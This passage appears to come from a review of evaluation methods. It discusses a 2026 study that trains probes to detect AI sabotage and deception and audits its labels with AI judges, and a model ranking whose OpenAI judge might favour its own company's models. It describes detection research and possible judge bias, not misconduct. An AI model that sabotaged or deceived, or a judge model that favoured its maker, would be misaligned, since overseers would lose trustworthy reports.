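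*Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage and deception, audited its labels and estimated that 0.74% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.57% to 0.99%. The audit counted a label as correct if Claude Fable 5 agreed with it, or if another model did in cases that Fable's safety filters flagged. The interval therefore covers sampling error but not mistakes by these models.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge a similar concern about using an OpenAI model to compare OpenAI's models with competitors', which they describe as possibly "marking its own homework". They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking of 15 models. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on one judge's biases, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share those biases.
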